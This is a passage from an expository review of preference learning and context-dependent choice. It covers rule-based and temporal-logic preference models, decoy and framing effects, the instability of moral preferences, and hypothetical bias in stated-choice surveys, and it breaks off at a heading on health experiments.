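Context can affect a choice by changing which properties matter to the chooser, or by changing which options have those properties. Dietrich and List illustrate this with guests choosing from a fruit basket. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. The same properties always matter to her, but whether a banana is the last one depends on the basket. Coco doesn't care which fruit he gets unless one is covered in chocolate. The smell makes him hungry,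 and then he wants the biggest. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, so adding a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket makes him take the banana. The framework can also describe the attraction and compromise effects, in which an extra option changes the choice among the others.

Two explanations fit a traveller who flies direct for work but switches to cheaper connecting flights on holiday. Paying may make the fare matter, or the traveller may always have cared about "costs me money", a property that depends on both the fare and the payer. Work bookings can't show which explanation is right, because the employer pays for all of them.

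Suppose that every work menu so far offered a direct flight at a high fare and a connecting flight at a low one, and that the employee always took the direct flight. The modeller's list of properties is "direct", "low fare" and "traveller pays". The modeller's explanation is that only directness matters on these trips. Dietrich and List define three predictors that differ in how far they extend such an explanation:

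- The cautious predictor covers a new context only if its options have exactly the same bundles of listed properties as those in some observed context.
- The semi-courageous predictor ignores properties of the options that don't matter to the person. The context's own properties must still match those of an observed context.
- The courageous predictor requires a match only on those context properties that changed what mattered to the person in the observed data.

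The table applies the rules to three new menus. The traveller considers only directness when the employer pays, and only the fare otherwise.

| New menu | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work trip to a new city: direct at a high fare, connecting at a low fare | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Work trip: direct at a low fare, connecting at a high fare | No prediction | Direct | Direct | Direct |
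| Holiday: direct at a high fare, connecting at a low fare | No prediction | No prediction | Direct | Connecting |

The courageous predictor gets the holiday wrong because it ignores who pays. The payer never varied in the data, so the data contain no case where a different payer changed what mattered.

Dietrich and List's theorem gives a sufficient condition for each predictor to be right wherever it makes a prediction. The cautious predictor is right if some explanation built from the listed properties fits all of the person's choices, including the unobserved ones. The semi-courageous predictor is right if the explanation fitted to the observed choices also holds in all other contexts, with the same ranking of bundles. In the example, that ranking would already have to put low fares above high ones, which the work bookings cannot show. The courageous predictor is right if, in addition,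 no further property of the context changes what matters to the person. The traveller violates this condition because paying makes them care about the fare.

These conditions concern choices that nobody has observed, so a modeller cannot confirm them from the data. Dietrich and List argue that the conditions become more plausible as the observed contexts become more numerous and representative. In their example, no observed menu included luxury goods, so the data cannot show whether the presence of luxury goods changes what a person cares about.

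Even the cautious predictor depends on the modeller's list of properties. If "traveller pays" isn't on the list, the holiday menu has the same bundles as a work menu, and the cautious predictor wrongly predicts the direct flight. The theorem still holds, but its condition isn't met, because no explanation built from the remaining properties can account for different choices from two menus that look identical. Listing every conceivable property wouldn't help either, because then no new menu would ever match an old one.

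The work bookings also fit other explanations. For example, the employee may care only about the fare and prefer higher ones. That explanation predicts that the employee would choose the connecting flight from the second menu in the table. It corresponds to the negative price weight that the fitting software returned for the same bookings, so unidentifiable preferences are as much a problem for rules as for weights. Dietrich and List suggest choosing among explanations by simplicity, by whether each property makes an observable difference, and by other evidence such as what people say. They also suggest that people may know what they are paying attention to better than they know why. If so, employees could reliably report what they look for in a flight, but not whether that changes when the company pays.

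### Rules about sequences of events

A robot or a car produces a sequence of events, and people may care about the order. Temporal logic expresses rules about sequences, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn both a person's goals and how the person ranks them. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first, then at least one other type. The worst outcomes are pollinating no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. The supervisor places two goals between these extremes without ranking them against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids.

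The algorithm receives pairs of sequences, each with a verdict: one is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. It arranges the sequences in a tree and merges branches unless doing so would contradict a verdict. The result is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, that assigns a rank to any sequence of the three flowers, of any length.

Rahmani and Fu prove that the algorithm recovers the true automaton if the sample is "characteristic". Roughly, the sequences must use every transition of the automaton, and the verdicts must be enough to distinguish all its states and determine the order of its ranks. They tested this with ten random samples of each size, comparing each sequence with a third of the others. No sample of 100 sequences was characteristic, but the algorithm still found the right automaton for three of them. With 700 sequences, eight samples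 were characteristic and the algorithm succeeded on nine. When each sequence was compared with half of the others, it succeeded on all ten.

Here a finite set of comparisons determines preferences over infinitely many sequences, which is a strong form of generalisation, but only within a single context. Rahmani and Fu could check whether a sample was characteristic because a computer generated the verdicts without errors from a known automaton. Nobody could check this with a real supervisor, because the definition of a characteristic sample refers to the automaton they are trying to learn. The automaton also has no transition for a rose, so it does not rank a sequence that includes one. But if the supervisor's preferences changed with the season, the automaton would keep ranking sequences as before, because the season is not part of its input.

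Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a rule with a score. An engineer writes a traffic rule as a temporal formula. Each part of the formula gets a number, which is positive if the drive satisfies that part and negative if it violates it. For a rule that requires both A and B, the score is

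$$r(A \text{ and } B) = \min\big(w_A \cdot r(A),\; w_B \cdot r(B)\big)$$

The algorithm learns the weights from people's comparisons but must keep them positive. The weights can therefore change the order among lawful drives but cannot make an unlawful drive's score positive, so every lawful drive scores above every unlawful one.

Eight people each compared 50 pairs of lawful simulated drives approaching a stop sign and 50 approaching a pedestrian crossing. On unseen pairs, the weighted formula predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign, against 75.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. At the crossing, the figures were 91.4% and 88.4%.

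Karagulle and colleagues then used one participant's stop-sign data to test comparisons that included unlawful drives. The Bradley–Terry model, trained only on lawful drives, ranked the lawful drive higher in 40% of 100 pairs of one lawful and one unlawful drive. After it was also trained on 50 such pairs, it ranked the lawful drive higher in 87% of new ones. The weighted formula ranked the lawful drive higher every time, because its positive weights guarantee that result.

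The Bradley–Terry model's inputs included a measure of how well each drive satisfied the rule, but it had no examples of violations, and its comparisons among lawful drives did not settle how to score one. The weighted formula succeeded because the engineer supplied the missing knowledge. Its perfect result measures agreement with the traffic rule rather than with the driver. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign. The formula is right to rule that out as a limit on what a car may do, but it is wrong as a prediction of what such a driver would choose.

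In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) used Formula 1 races at Monza to test a version of the method that searches for the best possible weights. The data are finishing orders rather than human preferences, but the context did change, since the 2025 test race had different cars and drivers from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 training races. The formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. With non-finishers included, it ordered 85.3% of pairs of cars correctly in both the training races and the 2025 race. When lap times were removed from the formula, accuracy rose to 90.2% in training but fell to 64.7% in 2025.

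A missing predicate (a yes-or-no condition that rules can refer to) seems to have caused this, but the evidence is weak. The test was a single race, and when Karagulle and colleagues excluded the non-finishers, both formulas scored 81.7% on it. When they chose the weights by random search, average accuracy in 2025, including non-finishers, was 78.8% with lap times and 78.9% without them. Leaving out lap times seems to have lowered accuracy by letting the more powerful optimiser overfit the earlier races.

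### A correct proof about the wrong formula

Engineers can use a learned formula to build a controller that provably satisfies it. This is verification, as defined earlier, because the proof concerns whether the system's behaviour satisfies the formula. The proof does not establish whether the formula describes what people want where the system operates, which is a question of validation.

The stop-sign formula in the driving study, for example, requires that the car never reverses and that, from some moment until the end of the recording, it stands still at the sign. This works for a simulated clip that ends at the sign. Over a whole journey, however, a car could satisfy the formula only by never driving on, and an engineer could correctly prove that a car does this.

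### How rules fail

A rule can lack a condition even though the model has a variable for it. The luggage rule, for example, ignores who pays. A utility function fails in the same way when it has one weight for the fare but needs two, depending on who pays. If the data include both work trips and trips that travellers paid for themselves, the rule's exceptions will cluster among the self-paid trips, so a modeller can find the missing condition. A utility function fitted to the same data may have an intermediate weight that suits neither kind of trip. If the data include only work trips, a modeller can't detect the problem in either model from the data.

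A missing predicate is harder to find. If nobody recorded who paid, the modeller can test every rule against every listed variable and still not find the cause. A score that lacks the feature has the same problem.

A predicate can also mean something different to the traveller in a new context, even if its definition stays the same. Suppose "low fare" means a ticket under 300 euros. On a work trip the traveller needs one ticket, but a family of four pays 1,160 euros at a "low fare" of 290. Replacing the predicate with "the cheapest flight on the menu" helps when prices differ between routes, but not when every flight on the menu is beyond the family's budget. A score based on the ticket price also doesn't reflect the family's total cost. But the score changes gradually with the fare, whereas a rule can reverse its result when the fare goes from 299 to 301 euros.

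Reasonable statements can contradict each other. Suppose a traveller says that direct and connecting flights are equally good, but keeps the two luggage rules. A direct flight with a checked bag then beats a direct flight with hand luggage, which equals a connecting flight with hand luggage. That connecting flight beats a connecting flight with a checked bag, which equals a direct flight with a checked bag. The first option would have to beat itself, so no ranking satisfies all the statements. Boutilier and colleagues, who give an abstract version of the example, suggest that such a person probably just wants the two variables to match. A score can represent that by giving one point for a match and none for a mismatch.

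A contradiction can suggest that a condition is missing. If the company adds holiday bookings to a net with no variable for the payer, the route table has to rank direct routes both above and below connecting ones. A Bradley–Terry model would turn the same bookings into a probability closer to one half, which looks like a mild preference. Such conflicts may be hard to find. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof that checking a CP-net against a set of comparisons is NP-hard, even when the two options in each pair differ in at most two variables. People also contradict themselves for no discoverable reason. In the driving study, every method was less accurate for the less consistent participants.

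### Whether giving no answer is safer

Rules can also fail by giving no answer, while a utility function always returns one. This may be an advantage of rules. The net with the empty row leaves the holidaymaker with two candidates, so an assistant can show both or ask which is better. The weights fitted to work bookings predict the faster, more expensive flight, with no warning that the context has changed.

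But a developer can also make a scoring model withhold predictions. A CP-net ranks one outcome above another only if every ranking consistent with its rules does. A developer can apply the same standard to weights by keeping every set that fits the bookings and accepting a prediction only when all of them give it. The three sets fitted to the work trips give different predictions about whether a traveller would take the three-hour flight at 300 euros, so the model would make no prediction. All three give the same prediction for the two-hour flight, so the model would predict that the holidaymaker takes it, and would usually be wrong. Withholding predictions protects against new kinds of option, but neither rules nor scores protect against changed preferences unless the model has a variable for whatever changed them.

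An unranked pair is also weak evidence that the context is new. A net with ten independent variables leaves 89% of pairs unranked even in its source context.

Finally, a deployed system usually has to act. For example, an online shop must list its products in some order. Boutilier and colleagues show that a program can quickly find an order that contradicts none of the rules, if the net has no cycles and its tables are complete. They consider this sufficient for a seller. But there are usually many such orders, so the program needs a tie-break to choose one. If the rules don't rank a direct evening flight against a connecting morning one, the shop may sort them by airline name or by its commission, and the customer can't tell whether the rules determined the order.

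Asking is a good fallback for a travel assistant, because a question takes the traveller a few seconds to answer and the answer fills a row of the table. A self-driving car has no time to ask. If its rules don't rank braking against continuing, its engineers need to have chosen a default in advance, and a default of braking may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

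## Experiments in which people's preferences change with context

When an assistant asks a traveller which flight is better, the traveller may not have an answer. Any answer may also change if another flight is offered, the question is worded differently or the traveller is asked on a different day. Researchers have tested for each of these problems and found it in some people some of the time.

### Adding an option that almost nobody wants

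Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The shop then adds a third, which costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. There is no reason to buy the third beer, because the first is better and costs the same. But the third isn't plainly worse than the second, because the second costs more.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested whether people choose an option (the target) more often when the menu also includes a decoy that is worse than the target but not worse than the other option (the competitor). They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with two attributes for each option. Students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time, but adding it raised the target's share by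 9.2 percentage points on average, which is known as the attraction effect. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons.

One pair of cars shows why a model with fixed scores can't reproduce it. Without a decoy, 44% of students chose car A and 56% chose car B. With a decoy that was worse than A, 66% chose A. For menus of any length, the Bradley–Terry model makes each option's share proportional to the exponential of its score, so

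$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_B}} = e^{u_A - u_B}$$

The ratio of A to B doesn't depend on the decoy's score, so the model must keep it at 44/56, or 0.79, whatever the third option is. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If nobody picks the decoy, the model must still predict 44% for A, and if 2% pick it, the prediction falls to 43%. The students' ratio with the decoy was at least 66/34, or 1.94. A model fitted to equal numbers of choices from both menus would predict about 55% for A on each, which is too high without the decoy and too low with it.

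Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, point out that any model that scores each option separately will rank two options the same way on every menu. More data would not fix this. They propose a score that takes both the option and the rest of the menu as inputs.

Differences between people can also change the ratio, as the earlier example of morning and midday travellers suggests. If a new beer appeals mainly to people who like cheap beer, it takes most of its customers from the cheap one, and the ratio changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same. But if everyone's preferences are stable, each person either keeps their old choice or switches to the new option, so no old option can gain share. Choice theorists call this regularity, and almost every standard model of choice requires it. The attraction effect violates it, so at least some people's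 choice between A and B must depend on which other options are available.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies of the attraction effect, which had been among the best-known findings in consumer research for three decades. The effect appeared almost only where numbers described every attribute. The clearest tests kept the options the same and changed how people saw one attribute. People saw a gamble's chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph.

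| Options | Format | Chose target, no decoy | Chose target, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, larger prizes | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, larger prizes | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

Across the project, the effect was significant in four of five purely numerical tests, but in none of the 27 studies where people could see, taste or otherwise directly experience at least one attribute. Several of the 27 were attempts to repeat published successes. When Frederick and colleagues added a diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape, the share choosing full-strength grape fell from 53% to 39%.

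These null results don't support the fixed ratio. In the 19 studies with everyday products such as fruit, mints and films, an average of about 6% of people chose the decoy, and the target's share fell by about 6 points. The decoy therefore took nearly all its customers from the option it resembled, whereas a fixed-score model predicts that it would take them from both. These averages combine small and noisy studies, but they suggest that the model's prediction for the target's share can be too high as well as too low.

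*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 produced a reliable one. The effect was substantially smaller when options were described in words or shown in pictures. By contrast, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a robust effect with both numbers and graphs, though its strength depended on the format and on the order of the options on the screen. Hasan and colleagues add that the leading psychological models take attribute values as inputs and make no prediction about format.

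A developer who measures the decoy effect on one screen and builds it into a preference model has no theory for predicting how large the effect will be on another. Flight search results list fares and durations as numbers, which makes them more like the beers than the Kool-Aid, so a travel model is probably among the models more exposed to the effect.

### How large the effect is in a shop

Laboratory experiments can show that an effect happens, but they are poor at showing how much it matters. The researcher typically picks two options that people like about equally, describes them with two attributes, and adds a single decoy that is easy to recognise as inferior. Real menus are longer and are not designed to isolate one comparison. Huber and colleagues expected that more options or more attributes would make a dominated option harder to recognise.

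Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the sales records and quality from ratings on a wine website. The records didn't show what was on the shelf, so they assumed that the wines a store sold on a given day were the options its customers had. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one rated higher, and checked whether sales shifted towards whichever wine beat the average of the others on both price and quality. They found a shift of roughly 1%.

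The 9-point and 1% figures are not directly comparable. An average of a dozen wines is a much vaguer decoy than one bad beer, and many shoppers won't have known the online ratings. The stores also weren't part of an experiment, so a shop's stock may reflect its customers' tastes. Still, most of Frederick and colleagues' laboratory studies of everyday products had fewer than 350 participants, far too few to detect a one-point change. Both results can be right if the effect exists in everyday choices but is small.

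A 1% difference hardly matters when a model predicts one shopper's next bottle, but it could matter for a retailer with millions of sales, or for a system that chooses which options to show and learns which decoys influence people's choices.

### The middle option and the largest slice

Adding an option can change how people choose among the existing ones, even when the new option is popular. In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which an option gains popularity when a new one makes it the middle choice. He and the psychologist Amos Tversky later tested this with cameras. People split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When a $470 model was also available, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. A model that gives each camera a fixed score and predicts 21% for the $470 one would have to predict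 about 40% for each of the others.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that attraction, compromise and similarity effects all robustly change the relative shares of existing options. Pooled estimates like these will be too high if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. This is a real concern for the attraction effect, given the many failures to find it reported in 2014.

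Choosing the middle camera may be sensible for someone who knows little about cameras and takes the range on sale as a guide to what people need. The economist Amartya Sen gave a clearer example of a sensible choice that depends on context. A guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. The guest has made no mistake, but the medium slice has gone from never chosen to always chosen, a bigger violation of regularity than any decoy has produced.

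Huber and colleagues acknowledge such cases, citing a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding a more expensive dish to the menu makes the previously most expensive one acceptable. They argue that their own effect is different because it doesn't depend on such a rule. The two beers themselves give a buyer no reason to care that a worse one is on the shelf.

As with Dietrich and List's polite fruit-eater, a modeller can make "largest slice on the plate" a feature, and the model then works for plates of any size. But if all the data came from dinner parties, the model would also predict that the guest leaves the largest slice when eating alone. A modeller who instead treated the menu dependence as a bias and removed it would predict that the guest takes the largest slice at dinner. The right correction depends on why the guest chose as they did, which the modeller can't learn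 from the choices alone.

### Choosing, pricing and wording

People can rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose between the bets, and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

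Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a mundane cause, such as low stakes or confusion, and designed experiments in 1979 to rule such causes out. The reversals persisted, even when the bets were for real money. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar prizes, while choosing draws more attention to the chance of winning.

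A model fitted to these choices would rank the safe bet above the risky one, and a model fitted to the prices would do the reverse, though each could have excellent held-out accuracy on its own kind of data. The company's travel assistant could likewise rank hotels in the wrong order if it learned from what people would pay for each one and then had to predict which they would book.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and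 a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although the outcomes were the same in both versions. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect roughly half the original size.

One objection is that some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two groups weren't choosing between the same programmes. That would make some people's choices more reasonable, but a model built only from the recorded numbers would still have no input for the wording.

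### Asking the same question again

People don't always give the same answer even when asked the same question. Two weeks after the decoy experiment, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. Excluding the few cases where someone had picked the decoy, 109 of 541 answers changed. In 69 of these, the student chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in the other 40 only when it was absent. If ordinary inconsistency changed answers equally often in both directions, it accounted for about 80 of the 109 changes, more than the decoy did.

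*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on three easy comparisons and 12–14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

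Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial comparisons, they took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. Answers were least stable when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three of up to five sessions. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs.

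Both projects also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the figure of about 74% for models of different people. They also generated answers that always followed one fixed rule, and models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed 88% of the time.

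They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rule's answers contained no noise. A person with fixed preferences who answers some questions inconsistently would also produce models that disagree more often.

Keswani and colleagues have a better test, checking whether disagreement grows with time. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was small (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable their fitted models were. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were not. The other groups were 49 people with stable answers but changing models and 55 with changing answers but stable models.

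The fitted models of the 153 changed most in the weight they gave to each feature. For this group, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change so far, though some of that correlation is automatic because a running total can only go up. People with stable answers instead came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, and the group that was stable on both measures also put more weight on the feature that mattered most to them.

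Instability also made people harder to predict. The paper reports an increase in error of "5-16%", meaning percentage points. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. This pooled model made more errors than the personal ones in every group, so its smaller gap doesn't mean that pooling helps.

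Part of that increase is unavoidable. If someone gives their less usual answer to a question 15% of the time, no model of their preferences can be expected to predict more than 85% of those answers. The 16-point figure also comes from held-out answers given in the same set of sessions, so it measures how predictable people are rather than how well a model transfers. To test transfer over time, Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests, errors for the people unstable on both measures rose significantly as more questions passed since training. The study lasted about two weeks, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. Doctors might be more consistent, and people might change more over several years.

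### Noise, bias, construction or a change of mind

These experiments don't settle whether people whose answers change with context still have stable underlying preferences. The possible explanations have different consequences for using a preference model in a new context.

A preference model can still work if the changes are noise. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 1.8 between two patients when someone picks the same one 86% of the time. It also predicts more changes when the scores are closer, as the kidney studies found. More answers would average out the noise, and the scores could then transfer to other contexts. But noise doesn't explain the results with decoys or the disease problem, where choices move mostly in one direction.

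A systematic shift could instead be a bias on top of a stable preference. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* and try to correct for the bias. In their example, people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, and a decoy, which is the same London trip without coffee. Their model assumes that people have a fixed utility for each trip but perceive it only roughly, so they also compare the trips' attributes. The London trip with coffee is clearly better than the one without, which gives people some evidence that it is good. The decoy can therefore draw people towards that trip even if their preferences are stable.

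De Peuter and colleagues compared the model with Bradley–Terry on four datasets of human choices, using a measure of misfit (lower is better). On hotel choices designed to produce context effects, the model reduced misfit from Bradley–Terry's 573 to 536. On choices among alternative-fuel cars, it reduced misfit only from 7,414 to 7,322, and a simpler model that lets the weights vary with the menu reached 7,290. Allowing for context therefore improves predictions, but how much depends on the data.

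If this view is right, a developer could remove the influence of the menu the data came from, keep the underlying utilities and use them with any menu. But the correction would have to transfer to the new menu too, and Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that its size depends on the display. Treating every menu effect as a bias would also remove effects that reflect real preferences, such as the polite guest's manners.

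Slovic and others have argued for a more radical explanation, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The reversals between choosing and pricing are the strongest evidence for this, since people seem to have no single ranking of the bets that both procedures could reveal. On this view, a model fitted to choices predicts only choices, so a developer who needs to predict prices has to collect prices. Averaging choices and prices would produce a ranking that describes neither. But participants in the kidney study almost never wavered on the easy comparisons, so a model restricted to clear cases could still transfer well even if people construct their answers to the hard ones.

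People may also change their minds. The old model was then right when fitted but is now out of date, and the remedy is to collect newer data and give recent answers more weight. That would be a mistake if the later answers were worse. Keswani and colleagues point out that participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they really cared about, or may have been tired. A developer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but people's choices could look identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

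## Comparisons of stated choices with actual behaviour

Asking people what they would choose is cheaper than observing what they do, and it works for options that don't exist yet. Economists call the answers stated preferences and people's actual choices revealed preferences. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) recounts that, for a long time, most economists thought the gap between the two was reason enough to ignore the answers. Researchers in transport, marketing and health used surveys anyway, and some later checked whether people had done what models fitted to the survey answers predicted.

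### Choice experiments

Surveys of stated choices are usually choice experiments. Researchers describe each option by a few attributes, vary these systematically, and ask people to choose from a series of small menus. They then fit a logit model, which is economists' name for the Bradley–Terry model extended to menus of any length. Many experiments also let people choose "none of these", in which case the model needs a constant for how attractive it is to take any option at all.

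If one of the attributes is money, dividing another attribute's weight by the weight on money gives the willingness to pay for that attribute. *A review of the application and contribution of discrete choice experiments* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2009) describes an experiment in which English family doctors wanted about £9 for each additional patient on their list.

A choice experiment could separate the weights on price and time, which the travel company's bookings left undetermined. Researchers can include fast cheap flights and slow expensive ones in a survey and ask employees to imagine paying for them, but imagining a payment is a different context from making one.

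### Hypothetical bias

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) defines hypothetical bias as the change in a measure that results from collecting choices in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. When a survey asks what people would pay, the bias is measured as the ratio of stated to actual payments. Haghani and colleagues report that ratios from meta-analyses range from 1.2, in Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020), to 3.13. In *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), which covers 131 studies, Penn and Hu found a ratio of about two, according to the news release *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018).

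Choice experiments have no single equivalent of this ratio. Researchers may compare the share of people who buy anything, the total value of a product, the value of one attribute, or market shares. Haghani and colleagues found 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones, and the results depended heavily on the field.

| Field | Studies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
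| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or no bias |
| Transport | 14 | All but 2 found bias |

The direction of the bias also varies. Shoppers tend to overstate what they would pay for a product, but drivers often understate what they would pay to save time. A congestion-pricing project in San Diego first showed this, and in a later laboratory experiment the stated value of avoiding a wait was 70% of the value when people really had to wait or pay. Haghani and colleagues suggest that someone filling in a survey at home underestimates how unpleasant a traffic jam is. They cite an experiment in which people paid more to avoid eating something nasty when the threat was real. Other transport studies found the opposite bias, including one in which people overstated the value of time saved on public transport. So a developer can't apply a correction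 factor from one field, or even one kind of trip, to another.

Stated choices seem to predict how people compare options better than whether they will buy at all. In an experiment with steaks, people overstated how likely they were to buy one, but the values they put on differences between steaks showed no significant bias. In another experiment, on donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people agreed to give when the money was hypothetical. In the model, the constant was wrong but the ratios of the weights were roughly right. If this holds for travel, a survey about family holidays could show how much employees would pay to save an hour, but greatly overstate how many of them would book.

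Most of the comparisons (39, counting psychology experiments) measured actual behaviour indirectly, using other experiments as the benchmark. Participants in those experiments typically had to carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Only seven comparisons used behaviour that people didn't know anyone was observing.

Researchers have tried to remove the bias by warning people about it before they answer, a method known as cheap talk. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average. That helps only if the values were too high, so it could increase the error for drivers who already understate the value of their time. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined twelve tests in detail and found only three clear successes.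 *Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques* (2024), a field comparison of real and hypothetical choices in the United States and China, found that advance warnings didn't work.

### The hepatitis B vaccination study

Health seems to be the field where stated choices transfer best, and Haghani and colleagues speculate that people take questions about their health more seriously than questions about products such as pasta. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) tested whether stated choices matched actual ones, using a decision that parents were about to face. The Netherlands planned to add hepatitis B to the standard vaccine for infants. The researchers wrote to a random sample of 2,000 parents with babies under two weeks old and analysed replies from 896.

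From each of four pairs of scenarios, parents picked the one in which they would be more inclined to vaccinate. The scenarios varied what parents knew about the infection risk and side effects, and whether they could choose a vaccine without the hepatitis B component. They also varied who said the vaccine was safe, who reported that a child had gone to hospital after receiving it, and whether the parents' friends vaccinated. After each choice, parents rated on a 10-point scale how certain they were that they would vaccinate, and the researchers treated ratings below 6 as refusals. Friends' behaviour had the largest weight in the fitted model.

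Four weeks later, the researchers offered the real vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study. For the 247 parents with complete data, they then compared the national vaccination register with what the model predicted from each parent's survey answers.

| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to vaccinate | 191 | 33 |
| Predicted not to vaccinate | 17 | 6 |

Lambooij and colleagues' model correctly predicted the vaccination decisions of 80% of parents. Predicting that every parent would vaccinate would have been more accurate, since 84% did, and would have required no information about individual parents. The model identified only 6 of the 39 parents who declined, and most of the parents it predicted would decline did vaccinate. Its predictions did not match behaviour significantly better than chance. The researchers call the result satisfactory for predicting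 acceptance, but that assessment is too favourable.

Several differences between the survey and the offer may have contributed. An ethics board required the researchers to ask parents who accepted to tell their family doctor, and to stress that insurance would cover any harm from the study. These requirements weren't part of the survey and may have put parents off. The survey may also have prompted some sceptical parents to read about the vaccine and change their minds. The scenario used for the predictions assumed that parents couldn't avoid the hepatitis B component, but they could decline and keep the standard vaccine. Each parent also made only four choices, which reveal little about that parent's individual weights.

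The 247 parents were also better educated and more favourable to vaccination than the other respondents. A sample with more refusers would have been a harder and more informative test of the model.

### How well health experiments predict behaviour

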